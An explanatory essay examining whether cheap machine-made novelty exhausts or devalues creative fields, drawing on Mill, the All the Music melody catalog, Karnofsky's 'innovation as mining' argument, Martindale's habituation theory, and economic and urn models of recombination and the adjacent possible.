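# Does cheap machine-made novelty exhaust or devalue creative fields?

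## What exhausting or devaluing a creative field would mean

Generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, pictures, sound or code on request, has made new songs, books and images very cheap to produce, and it is starting to do the same for research results. People disagree about what this abundance does to a creative field. One worry is exhaustion, which means that a field holds only so many good possibilities and faster production uses them up sooner. Another is devaluation, which means that plenty may remain to be found, but each work is worth less because so many others exist. Each term covers several claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

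The fear that a creative field will run out of new ideas is much older than computers. In his *Autobiography* (1873), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill recalled having this fear about music in his early twenties, as he recovered from a long depression that had begun in the autumn of 1826. It spoiled the great pleasure he was taking in the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon*. He reasoned that the octave has only five tones and two semitones, which combine in a limited number of ways, and that few of these combinations are beautiful. Composers must already have found most of the beautiful ones, he thought, leaving no room for "a long succession of Mozarts and Webers."

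Later in life, Mill found his worry that music would run out a little funny. He compared himself to the philosophers of Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*, who feared that the sun would burn out. The sun will in fact burn out, but not soon enough to trouble anyone. Whether the same is true of music depends on numbers that Mill did not give.

He also wrote that the pleasure of a mere tune "fades with familiarity," so listeners need either a rest from it or new tunes. This was part of his worry, because a finite stock of tunes would matter much less if people never tired of the ones they had.

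### Every melody on a hard drive

In 2019 two Americans did the count and then wrote out the results. Damien Riehl is a copyright lawyer, musician and programmer, and Noah Rubin is a programmer and musician. Their project, All the Music, began with eight pitches (the seven notes of a major scale plus the top note that completes the octave) and a length of 12 notes. Any of the eight pitches can fill each of the 12 places, so the number of melodies is 8 multiplied by itself 12 times:

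8^12 = 68,719,476,736

The technology site Input reported that figure when the project became news in early 2020. According to All the Music's *FAQs*, the program can write 300,000 items a second, so the whole set takes under three days. Songwriters in the United States face lawsuits over melodies they may never have heard, and Riehl and Rubin hoped to protect them by placing every melody in the public domain. They have since added minor scales, sets with 13 pitches, and some rhythm. Riehl now counts 471 billion melodies in the catalog, according to *471 billion melodies* on his website.

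Every short tune in a major key has now been written down. If that was what Mill feared, his fear has come true, but listeners didn't notice and songwriters kept writing songs. Why did it make no difference to them?

Partly because nobody heard the melodies. At five seconds each, the original set would take about 10,900 years to play.

The catalog is also no help to anyone who wants a good tune, because looking one up takes as many decisions as writing it. Mondol and Brown (2021), in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the standard result that picking out one item in a set takes a number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. For 8^12 melodies, that is 36 bits. Composing a 12-note melody from nothing also takes 36 bits, since it means choosing among eight pitches 12 times, at three bits a choice. Mondol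 and Brown cite Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel," in which librarians who possess every possible 410-page book must still search for the ones that mean something.

The catalog also leaves out rhythm. The law professor Nicolas (2023) points out that music theorists define melody as pitch and rhythm together, and that rhythm does more than pitch alone to make melodies distinct. If each of the 12 notes could take one of just four lengths, the number of melodies would rise by a factor of 4^12, to about 1.15 billion billion, and the same program would need roughly 122,000 years to finish. Riehl and Rubin agree that rhythm matters a great deal to music, but argue that it matters much less in court. They also agree that a song has lyrics, harmony, instruments and timbre besides its tune. Their best example is that "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star," "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" and the alphabet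 song share one melody, which many people are surprised to learn.

None of this refutes Mill, whose argument was about the number of beautiful combinations. A US federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed with him on that point in *Darrell v. Joe Morris Music Co* (1940). Two songs shared a sequence of eight notes, which recurred so often that it made up the greater part of each. The court let stand a finding that the later songwriters had not copied. The judges wrote that the scale allows an enormous number of permutations but "only a few are pleasing," so the same phrase will turn up again without any copying. Such coincidences are evidence that good short phrases are few, but they are weak evidence about whole songs, which combine many phrases with other elements.

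How much room is left for good new melodies depends heavily on what fraction of the possible combinations are worth hearing, which nobody has measured. By All the Music's rough figures, the streaming site SoundCloud has about 200 million songs with two to ten melodies each, or 400 million to 2 billion melodies. That is between 0.6% and 3% of the original catalog. If one combination in ten is worth hearing, nearly 7 billion good ones exist and most have not been written. If only one in a thousand is, there are about 69 million, and SoundCloud's musicians have already written enough melodies to cover them all several times over. The estimate is crude, because many real melodies repeat one another and many fall outside the catalog's limits.

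That fraction may not be fixed, because what counts as a worthwhile combination depends on who is listening, and audiences change. In an online discussion, *Are we running out of new music/movies/art from a metaphysical perspective?*, a participant revives Mill's fear by comparing songs to inventions, arguing that nobody can reinvent "Für Elise" any more than the light bulb and that very few songs remain to invent. The same discussion contains a good reason to doubt this, since taarab, a popular music of the East African coast, may not sound like good music to someone who grew up elsewhere.

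### Search space, novelty, diversity and quality

A search space is the set of all works or results that people could make in a field, only some of which are worth having. The rules of the 12-note catalog are narrow enough that its whole search space fits on a hard drive. The search space of recorded music is much larger, and nobody knows its limits.

Novelty is how far a work differs from the works that came before it. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, follow the philosopher Margaret Boden in separating a work that is new to the world from one that is new only to its maker. They also separate novelty from surprise, which concerns what a listener expects. A piece can be unlike anything in the archive and still, once it gets going, be quite predictable. Their measures are a proposal that they have not yet checked against listeners' judgments,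 but the distinctions hold without the measures. (How to score novelty across thousands of real works is a harder problem, and a later one.)

Diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. A concert with one famous piece from each of the past five centuries has high diversity but no novelty. A thousand near-identical songs in a style nobody had tried before would differ greatly from all earlier music but very little from each other.

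Quality is how good a work is for the people who hear, read or use it. A cat on a piano produces something highly novel, which may also be complex in the technical sense that it has no short description, but hardly anyone will want to hear it twice. Mondol and Brown make the same point with coin tosses, since a long record of them contains a lot of information but has little value. They contrast this with an algebra textbook, which in principle has a very short description because its contents follow from a few axioms and definitions. The textbook is valuable because it saves readers the long work of deriving the proofs. On their account, valuable objects are extremely rare among possible ones, which is a mathematical version of Mill's premise. However, their measure leaves out the audience, so it cannot be used to determine how many tunes people would enjoy.

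### What could run out

People who say that a field is exhausted may mean that someone has written down every combination, that makers have found every worthwhile one, or that each new find takes more effort than the last. All the Music listed every combination in one small search space, and the result suggests that a complete listing is harmless by itself. From here on, exhaustion means a fall in the number or quality of worthwhile possibilities left to find, or a rise in the effort needed to find one.

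A field can run out of good possibilities before anyone has listed every possibility, since people can find the last good tune without writing down the billions of bad ones. Good possibilities can also run out without first becoming harder to find. For example, editors publishing a dead composer's lost manuscripts might find each one as easily as the last until none are left in the archive.

Usually, finding something new would take more effort long before a field ran out. Suppose a search space holds N combinations, of which G are worthwhile, and makers have already found k of those. Someone who tries combinations at random has a (G − k)/N chance of finding a new worthwhile one on each try, and so needs N/(G − k) tries on average. If one combination in a thousand is worthwhile, the first find takes about 1,000 tries. The next takes about 2,000 once half of the worthwhile combinations have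 been found, and 10,000 once nine-tenths have. The tenth that remain undiscovered may still be a very large number.

Composers do not search at random, so only the general pattern of this result should apply to them. A machine that cut the effort of making each attempt to a tenth would cancel the whole rise up to the nine-tenths mark, but only if judging each attempt also took a tenth of the effort. If a person still has to listen to all 10,000 attempts, most of the saving disappears.

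### What could lose its worth

Devaluation means that a work becomes worth less because many others exist, even though the work itself has not changed. People may mean that makers earn less, that one more work adds less to society, or that audiences enjoy existing works less. Two ideas from economics help separate these meanings.

Imagine a town of 100 people with one album on sale, at $10. Each person would pay up to $15 for it. The difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay is the consumer surplus, here $5 a person or $500 in all. The maker takes in $1,000. (Copies cost nothing to produce.)

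Now a second album appears at the same price. Everyone likes it slightly more and would pay up to $16 for it, and nobody wants two albums, so the whole town switches. The new maker earns $1,000, the old maker loses $1,000, and each listener gains only a dollar. The social value of a new work is what it adds to everyone's welfare minus what it takes from other works. Here it is $100, a tenth of the new maker's income. If the album cost $300 to record, its maker makes a $700 profit, while the town as a whole is $200 worse off.

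The same town, starting again with its one $15 album, shows that each sort of devaluation can happen alone.

If the threat of machine-made competition forces the price down from $10 to $2, the maker's income falls from $1,000 to $200 and each listener's surplus rises from $5 to $13. The album sounds as good as ever, and a new album worth $16 to everyone would still add $100 of value. The maker's loss is severe, and all of it is a transfer to the audience.

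Or suppose the price stays the same and someone releases a second album exactly as good as the first. Nobody switches, so the first maker's income and the listeners' pleasure don't change. The second album adds no value, although the first added $1,500 when the town had no music.

Or say that imitations of the album play in every shop until people grow tired of the sound and would pay only $12 for the original. At $10 they all still buy it, so the maker still earns $1,000, but each listener's surplus drops from $5 to $2. A fresh album worth $16 to each listener would now add $400 of value instead of $100, because listeners have tired of the old one. This is close to Mill's point that fading tunes need novelty to replace them.

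Riehl and Rubin argue that cover versions take almost nothing from sales of the original and often revive interest in it. This is plausible, though they offer no sales data. Even if they are right, enjoyment can fall while sales hold steady, as it did in the town.

A field can also be devalued without being exhausted. It could have endless good works still to find and yet gain little from the next one, because its audience already has more than it can use. And when an archive has no boxes left to search, the manuscripts that people already love are no less valuable.

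There are five competing views about which of these things cheap production causes. Some people hold, with the young Mill, that the best ideas run out and that what remains is worse or harder to reach. Others reply that each new work makes possible works that nobody could have made before it. A third group expects good new works to keep coming but to add little, since audiences have only so many hours and a new work mostly takes them from something else. A fourth group argues that more attempts yield better works because nobody can tell in advance which will be good. Finally, some fear that cheap imitations spoil the originals, even for people who never choose to buy an imitation. The disagreement comes down to whether the range of possible works grows as people explore it, how well anyone can predict quality, how much of a new work's audience comes from older works, and whether near-copies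 make the original less enjoyable.

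## The view that the best ideas get used up

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises a more recent version of Mill's worry about combinations of notes. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, he asks why no composer of the past 200 years has a reputation to match Beethoven's, although far more people are alive, more of them can read, and writing and recording music has become much easier. He asks the same about Shakespeare and Darwin. He favors an explanation he calls "innovation as mining," in which ideas get harder to find as people find more of them, in art as well as in science, so keeping up the same rate of discovery takes ever more effort.

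He considers two rival explanations. The "golden age" hypothesis is that some past societies were better than modern ones at producing great work, and might be worth copying. The "bad taste" hypothesis is that the old masters don't deserve their lead, because critics are biased toward the past.

### Counting famous people

Karnofsky takes his figures for 1400 to 1950 from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003). Murray measured how much space reference works devote to about 4,000 artists, writers, thinkers and scientists. He regards the result as a measure of excellence, but Karnofsky uses it only as a measure of critical acclaim.

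The number of acclaimed figures rose over those centuries, which doesn't look like exhaustion. Relative to population, the number was roughly level for art, literature and music, except between about 1450 and 1650, when it was some 50% higher. For science, it still rose. A decline appears only when Karnofsky divides by what he calls the effective population, the people with enough education and health to have a realistic chance of producing top work. His *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"* estimates the growth of this group from literacy, urbanization, extreme poverty and university degrees. He admits the estimates are rough, but the details hardly matter for this period, because output per head in the arts was about level and any allowance for better schooling and health turns it into a decline.

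The case therefore depends on whether schooling and nutrition create more potential Beethovens. Karnofsky, in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, quotes a reader, Ben Todd, who suggests that perhaps one person in 10 million is a top innovator and that more education doesn't change this. Karnofsky finds this hard to believe, because innovation was concentrated in a few places for so long. His tables support his doubt, showing that Norway had no acclaimed figures between 1400 and 1750, then 3.2 per million people in the second half of the 19th century, the time of Ibsen and Grieg. Something about their circumstances must have kept earlier Norwegians from producing such work, or at least from being recorded in reference books.

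For newer art forms, Karnofsky counted entries in critics' rankings of films, albums, television shows and video games. Each form had an early surge of top-ranked works, followed by fewer per potential creator. This pattern is consistent with people using the easiest ideas first, though Karnofsky says he doesn't particularly stand behind the charts that adjust for the number of potential creators.

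### Golden ages and bad taste

Karnofsky doubts that golden ages explain much. If culture were the main cause, he would expect the lines to rise and fall, with some later peaks higher than the early ones, but he sees few such peaks. He also hasn't heard a convincing account of what earlier societies did better.

Ancient Greece is the hardest case for Karnofsky. Between 450 and 401 BCE it produced 28 acclaimed figures, or about 23 per million people, four times the rate of Rembrandt's Netherlands. He attributes this to the Greeks being early, just as the first person to work on a jigsaw puzzle may make the most noticeable progress without having the best technique.

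He also looked at rankings of the greatest baseball and basketball players. They favor past players, although he has little doubt that the standard of play has risen a lot in both sports. He offers this as a reason to distrust nostalgia, but it is also a problem for his own account of art. If early players win the most acclaim even though their sport has improved, early composers could too, even if plenty of good music is left to write.

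Karnofsky later conceded that he had undersold "bad taste" as an explanation, partly because he had felt awkward about saying it. He cites a comparison of *Rolling Stone*'s lists of the 500 best songs from 2004 and 2021. Both lists put the peak of popular music decades in the past, but the 2021 list put it about seven years later than the 2004 list did, as if the voters favored the music of their youth. One of his readers, Jeff Sackmann, pointed out that so much later classical music imitates Beethoven that nobody now could replace him as its founder.

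Another reader, Vadim A., blamed crowding. Suppose that a few centuries ago 100 serious books came out in a year and educated people read 50 of them. If 10,000 come out now and marketing or luck gets 500 of them noticed, thousands of equally good books will never have a chance at fame. Karnofsky agrees that this is probably much of the explanation, but not all of it. He argues that if 100 times as many people write music, the few pieces that reach the top should be better than the old ones, yet critics don't rate them higher. His argument works only if the best pieces do reach the top, and in Vadim A.'s example critics never open most of the books.

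By the end of this exchange, Karnofsky thought that people who could forget about reputation might find "no stagnation to explain at all" in art. He did not extend this to science and technology, where some of the evidence, such as crop yields, does not depend on critics' taste.

### How admired works could narrow the choice

If counts of famous artists can't settle the matter, more depends on whether artistic ideas could run short even in principle. Many people find that absurd because, although nobody can discover gravity again, they see nothing to stop someone from writing another play as good as *Hamlet*.

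In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky says that a work is great for a group of people if they judge it so, and that different groups may disagree. He then argues that people enjoy a work less when it closely resembles something they already know. A new film that copied *Star Wars* with small improvements would probably give viewers less pleasure than seeing *Star Wars* again. If both claims are true, every work that an audience admires rules out others like it, and the next artist has less to choose from.

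Karnofsky supports this view by comparing film sequels with software updates. Film-makers can reuse whatever worked the first time, often with a larger budget, yet the sequel is usually worse. He admits in a footnote that he has no data for this. New versions of software, where users want usefulness rather than originality, are almost always better.

But sequels could also be worse because studios make them to films that turned out unusually well. The same team's next film would probably be worse even if audiences didn't care about originality. Software also gets new versions when it succeeds, yet it improves, which gives Karnofsky's view some support. But programmers keep nearly all of the old code and add to it, while a film crew has to write and shoot a new film.

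He allows two exceptions. The first is work for experts who want innovation above all. They may never run short of it, because they know the earlier works and enjoy seeing an artist extend or subvert them, but other people may be unable to follow the results. His example is Captain Beefheart's album *Trout Mask Replica*, which rock critics revere and most people would find hard to sit through. The second is purely commercial work, whose audience often doesn't know the older material or doesn't mind hearing it again. Vanilla Ice's "Ice Ice Baby" was a hit although it borrowed from "Under Pressure," by Queen and David Bowie.

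These exceptions narrow the claim a good deal. Karnofsky thinks it gets harder to make work that experts consider original and that also pleases a wide public, as Beethoven and Shakespeare did. Such work is a small part of what people read, watch and listen to.

The argument also implies that what gets used up is an audience's tolerance for works that resemble ones it already knows, so each new audience starts afresh. Karnofsky saw the fantasy film *Willow* as a small child, before he knew the stories it recycles, and still considers it a classic. *The Lord of the Rings* felt less fresh to him because he encountered it after *Willow*. He proposes testing the effect by telling some people that work A influenced work B, telling others the reverse, and comparing their ratings.

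Works nobody has heard, like the melodies on Riehl and Rubin's hard drive, therefore don't rule anything out. Machine-made songs would narrow the choice only as far as people listened to them.

### Boredom and the end of the arts

In *Aesthetic Evolution*, the psychologist Colin Martindale (1986) bases a theory of art history on audiences' habituation, the weakening of their response to something repeated. If artists kept making similar works, people would like them less and less, so each generation has to offer something more striking. Paintings can't keep getting larger, and poems can't get louder, so works mostly become more novel and complex.

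Martindale argues that artists working within a style find new combinations by letting their minds drift toward dreamlike thought, and their images become stranger. Eventually this stops working. He considers the possibility that the style is exhausted, meaning that the works still unwritten "would be too similar to existing ones," which is also Karnofsky's premise. Artists then loosen the rules, and obvious ideas become new again. French poets of the 19th century accepted that "like" had to join things that were alike in some way. Around 1900, poets dropped this rule, which let Paul Éluard write that the earth is blue like an orange.

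To test the theory, Martindale had a computer analyze about 3,000 words from each of 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. An index of the variety, difficulty and ambiguity of their language rose steadily over the period. Dreamlike content rose too, but in waves, dipping when a new style came in. Prose from the *Annual Register*, a yearly account of world events, showed neither trend. He reported similar results for Italian paintings and for 252 themes from classical music, although the Italian composers didn't fit the pattern.

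Martindale expanded this work into a book, *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). The statistician Cosma Shalizi criticized its analysis of Beethoven in *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together* (2010). Martindale had averaged his scores for neighboring years and fitted an equation that accounted for 50% of the variation. Shalizi did the same with random numbers. In 1,000 runs, the equation typically accounted for 43% of the variation, and in 28% of runs it accounted for more than Martindale's 50%. Averaging neighboring values creates waves even in random data, so the cycle Martindale reported in Beethoven's career may be pure noise.

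Shalizi's test does not undermine the steady rise in the poets' language, because averaging would not produce it. But the rise is poor evidence that good poems were running out, since it shows that poets kept moving toward less usual language for more than four centuries and apparently kept finding it. Kozbelt (2021), in *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, admires the theory but notes that the quality Martindale measured has little direct connection to greatness. Later in life, Martindale went further and declared the high arts already extinct. Kozbelt suggests looking instead at popular art, where beauty and enjoyment still matter most.

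Shalizi also quotes the historian Joseph Levenson, whose objection applies to Karnofsky too. Levenson thought Chinese painting had gone as far as its idiom allowed by the late 17th century, yet painters carried on happily for generations. In 1692 Wang Hui wrote on one of his landscapes that it was a copy of a copy of a Song dynasty work, made some 400 or more years earlier. Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when the people who practice it think so. If he is right, whether audiences value a work less for resembling earlier ones depends on their culture.

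Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, expected the sciences to end along with the arts. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that artists had been loosening their rules since ancient times and now had none left to loosen. He thought chemistry and biology would soon run out of deep problems. Physics and mathematics had no natural end, in his view, but physics was becoming too expensive and its aims too unclear, and the human brain might not be capable of the mathematics of the future.

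Two Caltech professors, the chemist Richard Dickerson and the biologist Max Delbrück, reviewed Stent's book side by side. Delbrück found Stent persuasive on the limits of progress. Dickerson complained that Stent considered some sciences finished because their subject was finite, but considered physics finished because its subject was infinite. He added that Stent's history of music ignored jazz and rock, in which musicians had returned to older harmonies instead of breaking more rules.

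Dickerson's best point was about farming. Early farmers domesticated a wide range of animals and plants within a fairly short time and then added very few. A farmer who measured progress by new species would have concluded, correctly by that measure, that it was over. But surplus food let other people become artisans, and cities and writing followed. One field can run out of new ideas while inventive people move to others, as many moved from painting to film. Karnofsky answers arguments of this kind by saying that major new fields are getting rarer too. He counts six natural and formal sciences that had taken their modern form by the end of the 17th century, and only three or four that have appeared since 1800.

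Stent still thought that science was reaching diminishing returns when the journalist John Horgan interviewed him in the 1990s for *The End of Science*, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book.

### If quality is a lottery

If ideas get harder to find, only more innovators can keep discoveries coming. Karnofsky thinks that over centuries these are most likely to come from population growth and artificial intelligence. He also expects AI to produce a nearly infinite amount of music more brilliant than Beethoven's, which would mean that the best ideas are far from used up. Two simple models show what effect faster production would have, and what that effect depends on.

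In the first, the quality of each new work is a random draw, and audiences care only about the best one so far. Nothing gets used up, because earlier draws don't change the odds of later ones. The quality of the best of n works will be about the level that one work in n exceeds. That level depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast works become rarer as quality rises.

With an exponential tail, the share of works better than x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = ln n, so each tenfold rise in n adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, the share better than x is 1/x², which shrinks much more slowly. The best work then has quality √n, and a tenfold rise in n multiplies it by about 3.2. If quality has a ceiling, say because works are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best is about 1 − 1/n, and more attempts soon add almost nothing. (The units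 differ from column to column in the table, so only the change down each column means anything.)

| Works tried | Best, exponential tail | Best, Pareto tail | Best, quality capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |

Breaking the record becomes harder in all three cases. The newest of n works has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the thousandth has one chance in 1,000 and the millionth has one in a million. An observer might think ideas were running out even though the supply hadn't changed. Chance can't fully explain Beethoven's standing, though. If 100 times as many people have composed since his day as had composed up to then, the earlier group has only a 1 in 101 chance of including the best composer. Either later composers were worse or critics judge them unfairly.

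If a machine made a thousand times as many works as people do, and they were as good on average, its best work would be 6.9 units better than the best human work under the exponential tail and 32 times as good under the Pareto tail. If the machine's works were only half as good on average, it would need to make four times as many as people to match their best under the Pareto tail. Under the exponential tail, it would need the square of the number of human works, so matching the best of a thousand human works would take a million attempts.

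In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones gives a general theorem relating the best draw from a distribution of ideas to the number of draws and the shape of the distribution's tail. He shows that growth can be sustained without a Pareto tail, which economists had thought necessary. Thinner tails are enough if new ideas are combinations of earlier ones, because the number of possible draws then grows exponentially. Ten ingredients make about 1,000 combinations, and 20 make about a million.

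Nobody knows which tail describes the quality of songs or novels. Murray found that a small fraction of people receive most of the attention in reference works. That is a heavy tail, but it measures fame, which may be far more unequal than quality. Studying ordinary works wouldn't help much, because a curve can fit typical cases very well and still be badly wrong about the extremes. The online essay *Forecasting extreme outcomes* illustrates this with human height.

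### If audiences reject near-copies

The second model is a literal version of Karnofsky's premise. Works differ along several dimensions, such as tempo, harmony and mood, and an audience can distinguish 10 levels of each. Two works that match on every dimension count as copies, and the audience wants only the first. Two dimensions allow 10 × 10 = 100 distinct works, and ten allow 10^10, or 10 billion.

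A machine that makes a million works a day, all different and all heard by someone who remembers them, would fill the two-dimensional field in about nine seconds and the ten-dimensional one in 27 years. If only one place in a million holds a good work, the ten-dimensional field has just 10,000 good works, and the machine would use up about one a day.

The result depends heavily on how finely the audience can tell works apart. If people could distinguish only 5 steps instead of 10 in each of ten dimensions, there would be room for fewer than 10 million works, and the machine would fill that space in ten days.

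Some evidence on the size of real fields comes from product design. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2009) studied what happens when people generate many ideas in parallel, which risks duplication. They estimated that the narrowest area they looked at held about 1,000 distinct ideas and the broader ones more than 2,000. In the model, a field needs only three dimensions to have 1,000 places. Kornish and Ulrich also found that the most distinctive ideas were not generally the most valuable. Good ideas tended to resemble other ideas, so people working separately may crowd into the better parts of a field first.

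A product idea, however, is much less detailed than a finished song, and two songs that began from the same idea can sound nothing alike. Songwriters have more room for new work when listeners notice more of those differences, which people can learn to do. If listeners noticed one more dimension, the machine would take 270 years instead of 27.

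## The view that each new work makes room for others

The search space in a real creative field may grow as people explore it, because existing works and tools become ingredients for later works. A finished song gives other musicians something to sample, answer or parody, and a new instrument lets them write music that nobody could have played before. The ten-dimensional field in the last example, by contrast, has room for 10 billion works no matter how many already exist.

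### Counting the combinations

The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing the varieties it already has. His example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. The light bulb then became an ingredient for desk lamps and headlights.

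A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500, so ten times as many ideas give roughly 100 times as many pairs. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, starts with 100 ideas and supposes that 1% of pairs are useful, since most combinations, such as chicken ice cream, won't be. Each useful pair becomes a new idea, and people then test the new pairs it makes possible. The table continues his example, rounding down.

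| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs not yet tested | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Ideas don't run out here, but somebody has to test all those pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would pay for 21 million tests a year, and the seventh round would take more than seven years. From then on, the number of possible ideas hardly matters, and progress depends on how many tests people can afford. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is limited by people's ability to turn a glut of possible ideas into usable ones. In music, testing a combination means listening to it, and at three minutes a song, the seventh round would take one person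 about 870 years of nonstop listening.

The explosive growth also depends on the share of useful pairs staying at 1%. If that share falls fast enough, growth can stop, and nothing in the model explains why it wouldn't fall. Karnofsky's mining view is about how many good combinations remain, so a huge total number of combinations doesn't refute it.

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) counts combinations of every size, so n ideas make 2^n of them. Clancy estimates that 266 ideas make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But the number of discoveries also depends on a parameter for how far researchers have used up the good combinations. At its most pessimistic value, discoveries grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so someone with 20 ideas makes just twice as many discoveries as someone with 10, despite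 having about 1,000 times as many combinations to choose from.

Jones's more hopeful result is that combinations keep growth going even when very good ideas are extremely rare. But he assumes that sifting through the possibilities takes no resources, and Clancy points out that progress in the model would slow down if it did.

Some of the best measurements come from drugs, because chemists can list their ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined known groups in a new way, and only 13% introduced a group no earlier drug had used. New groups became rarer while recombinations became more common. In a growth model Teng fitted to the data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually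 stops it.

These figures support both sides, since new ingredients became harder to find but the old ones still had plenty of uses. However, among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups raised their makers' share prices more and drew more citations from later patents. Teng also counted new molecules in one fairly simple class of drugs, and a new molecule may not relieve an allergy any better than an old one.

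### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for things one step away from what already exists. Each step brings more things within reach. For example, nobody could have shared videos online when connections carried only 14.4 kilobits a second. Kauffman and three co-authors have applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018). In their model, people combine and modify goods in the same way for 200,000 years, and a very long period of slow change ends in a sudden takeoff. The match with history is suggestive, but history provides only one such takeoff to compare with the model.

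Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, wanted a version that they could test against data. They imagined an urn of colored balls, in which each color is a song, a word or an idea and each draw is somebody making or using it. The rules are:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its color.
2. Put it back with ρ (rho) more balls of the same color, because people repeat and imitate what they know.
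3. If nobody has drawn that color before, also add ν + 1 balls (ν is the Greek letter nu), each in a brand-new color. These are the works that the new one makes possible.

Suppose that ρ is 2, ν is 1 and the urn starts with ten colors. If the first ball drawn is red, it goes back with two more red balls and two balls of new colors, so the number of untried colors rises from 10 to 11. If the next ball is also red, the urn gains two more red balls and nothing else. The untried colors never run out, but balls of familiar colors accumulate.

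After n draws that have produced D distinct colors, the number of untried colors is the starting number plus νD, because each first draw uses up one and adds ν + 1. The urn also gains ρ copies at every draw, so if ν is less than ρ, nearly all of its balls are eventually copies, about ρn of them. The chance that the next draw is new is then roughly νD/ρn. From an exact version of this equation, Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible*, derive how the number of distinct colors grows:

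D ∝ n^(ν/ρ), when ν is less than ρ

*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) lists the other cases. If ν is greater than ρ, the number of distinct colors, D, grows in proportion to the number of draws, n. If the two are equal, D grows only slightly more slowly, as n/ln n. If ν is zero, each newly drawn color brings in just one replacement, and D grows very slowly, as ln n.

With ν at 1 and ρ at 2, the exponent is 0.5, so a hundredfold rise in works gives a tenfold rise in distinct ones. If 10,000 works include 100 distinct ones, a million include 1,000. Over that range, the number of untried colors rises from 110 to 1,010, while the chance that the next work is new falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. People who say that the field is still opening up and people who say that new ideas are getting harder to find are therefore both right, because there are more untried colors but each new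 one takes more works to reach.

If machines cut the cost of a work by 99%, the money that used to pay for 10,000 works would pay for a million, and the number of distinct works would rise tenfold. But if cheap production mainly led to more imitation, ρ would rise. At ρ = 4, the exponent is 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in works would only roughly triple the number of distinct ones.

Tria and colleagues compared the urn model with records of four activities: the words in about 4,600 Project Gutenberg books, 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia, and the tags people put on links at the bookmarking site del.icio.us. In each, the number of distinct items grew roughly as a power of the total number of items. The last column shows what the exponents imply.

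| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | Rise in distinct items when the total rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg books | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 8-fold |
| Last.fm, by artist | A user's first play of an artist | 0.56 | 13-fold |
| Last.fm, by song | A user's first play of a song | 0.68 | 23-fold |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 35-fold |
| del.icio.us | A new tag, or a user's first use of one | 0.78 | 36-fold |

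They also checked whether one novelty led to another. In the listening data, for instance, plays of the same artist were closer together than in a shuffled copy, as they would be if hearing one song led people to look for more by that artist.

This is rather indirect evidence about art. The Last.fm users were listening to music, not composing it, and someone who played an album from start to finish would produce the same bunching. The Wikipedia and del.icio.us records do include things that were new to the world, and Tria and colleagues say they treat discovery and invention alike mainly because these records follow the same pattern. They acknowledge that they could observe only what people did, not what each novelty made possible. The colors in the urn also don't differ in quality, so the model can't show whether the thousandth distinct work is worth as much as the hundredth.

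### Cameras, pianos and guitars

People who hold this view usually argue from history. Photography became public in 1839 and soon took over much of the trade in portraits. On a common account, Impressionism arose because painters no longer had to compete on likeness and turned to color and passing light, which the cameras of the time captured badly. The Impressionists held their first exhibition in 1874, in the former studio of the photographer Nadar.

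Around 1700 Bartolomeo Cristofori, an instrument maker in Florence, built a keyboard instrument with hammers, the piano. Players could vary its volume by touch, which they couldn't do on a harpsichord, and Beethoven's piano sonatas depend on this. Guitarists in the 1930s took up electric guitars largely to be heard over dance bands. A generation later, Jimi Hendrix made music out of feedback and distortion, which had started as faults of the equipment.

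People choose these examples because they know how the stories ended. Few mention the arpeggione, a kind of bowed guitar that appeared in Vienna in 1823. Schubert wrote a sonata for it the next year, but hardly anyone else wrote for it, and musicians now usually play the sonata on a cello or viola. A fair count would include all the inventions that led to little new work. It is also hard to say how much the camera influenced painters, because they had just gained paint in metal tubes, which made working outdoors easier, and were collecting Japanese prints.

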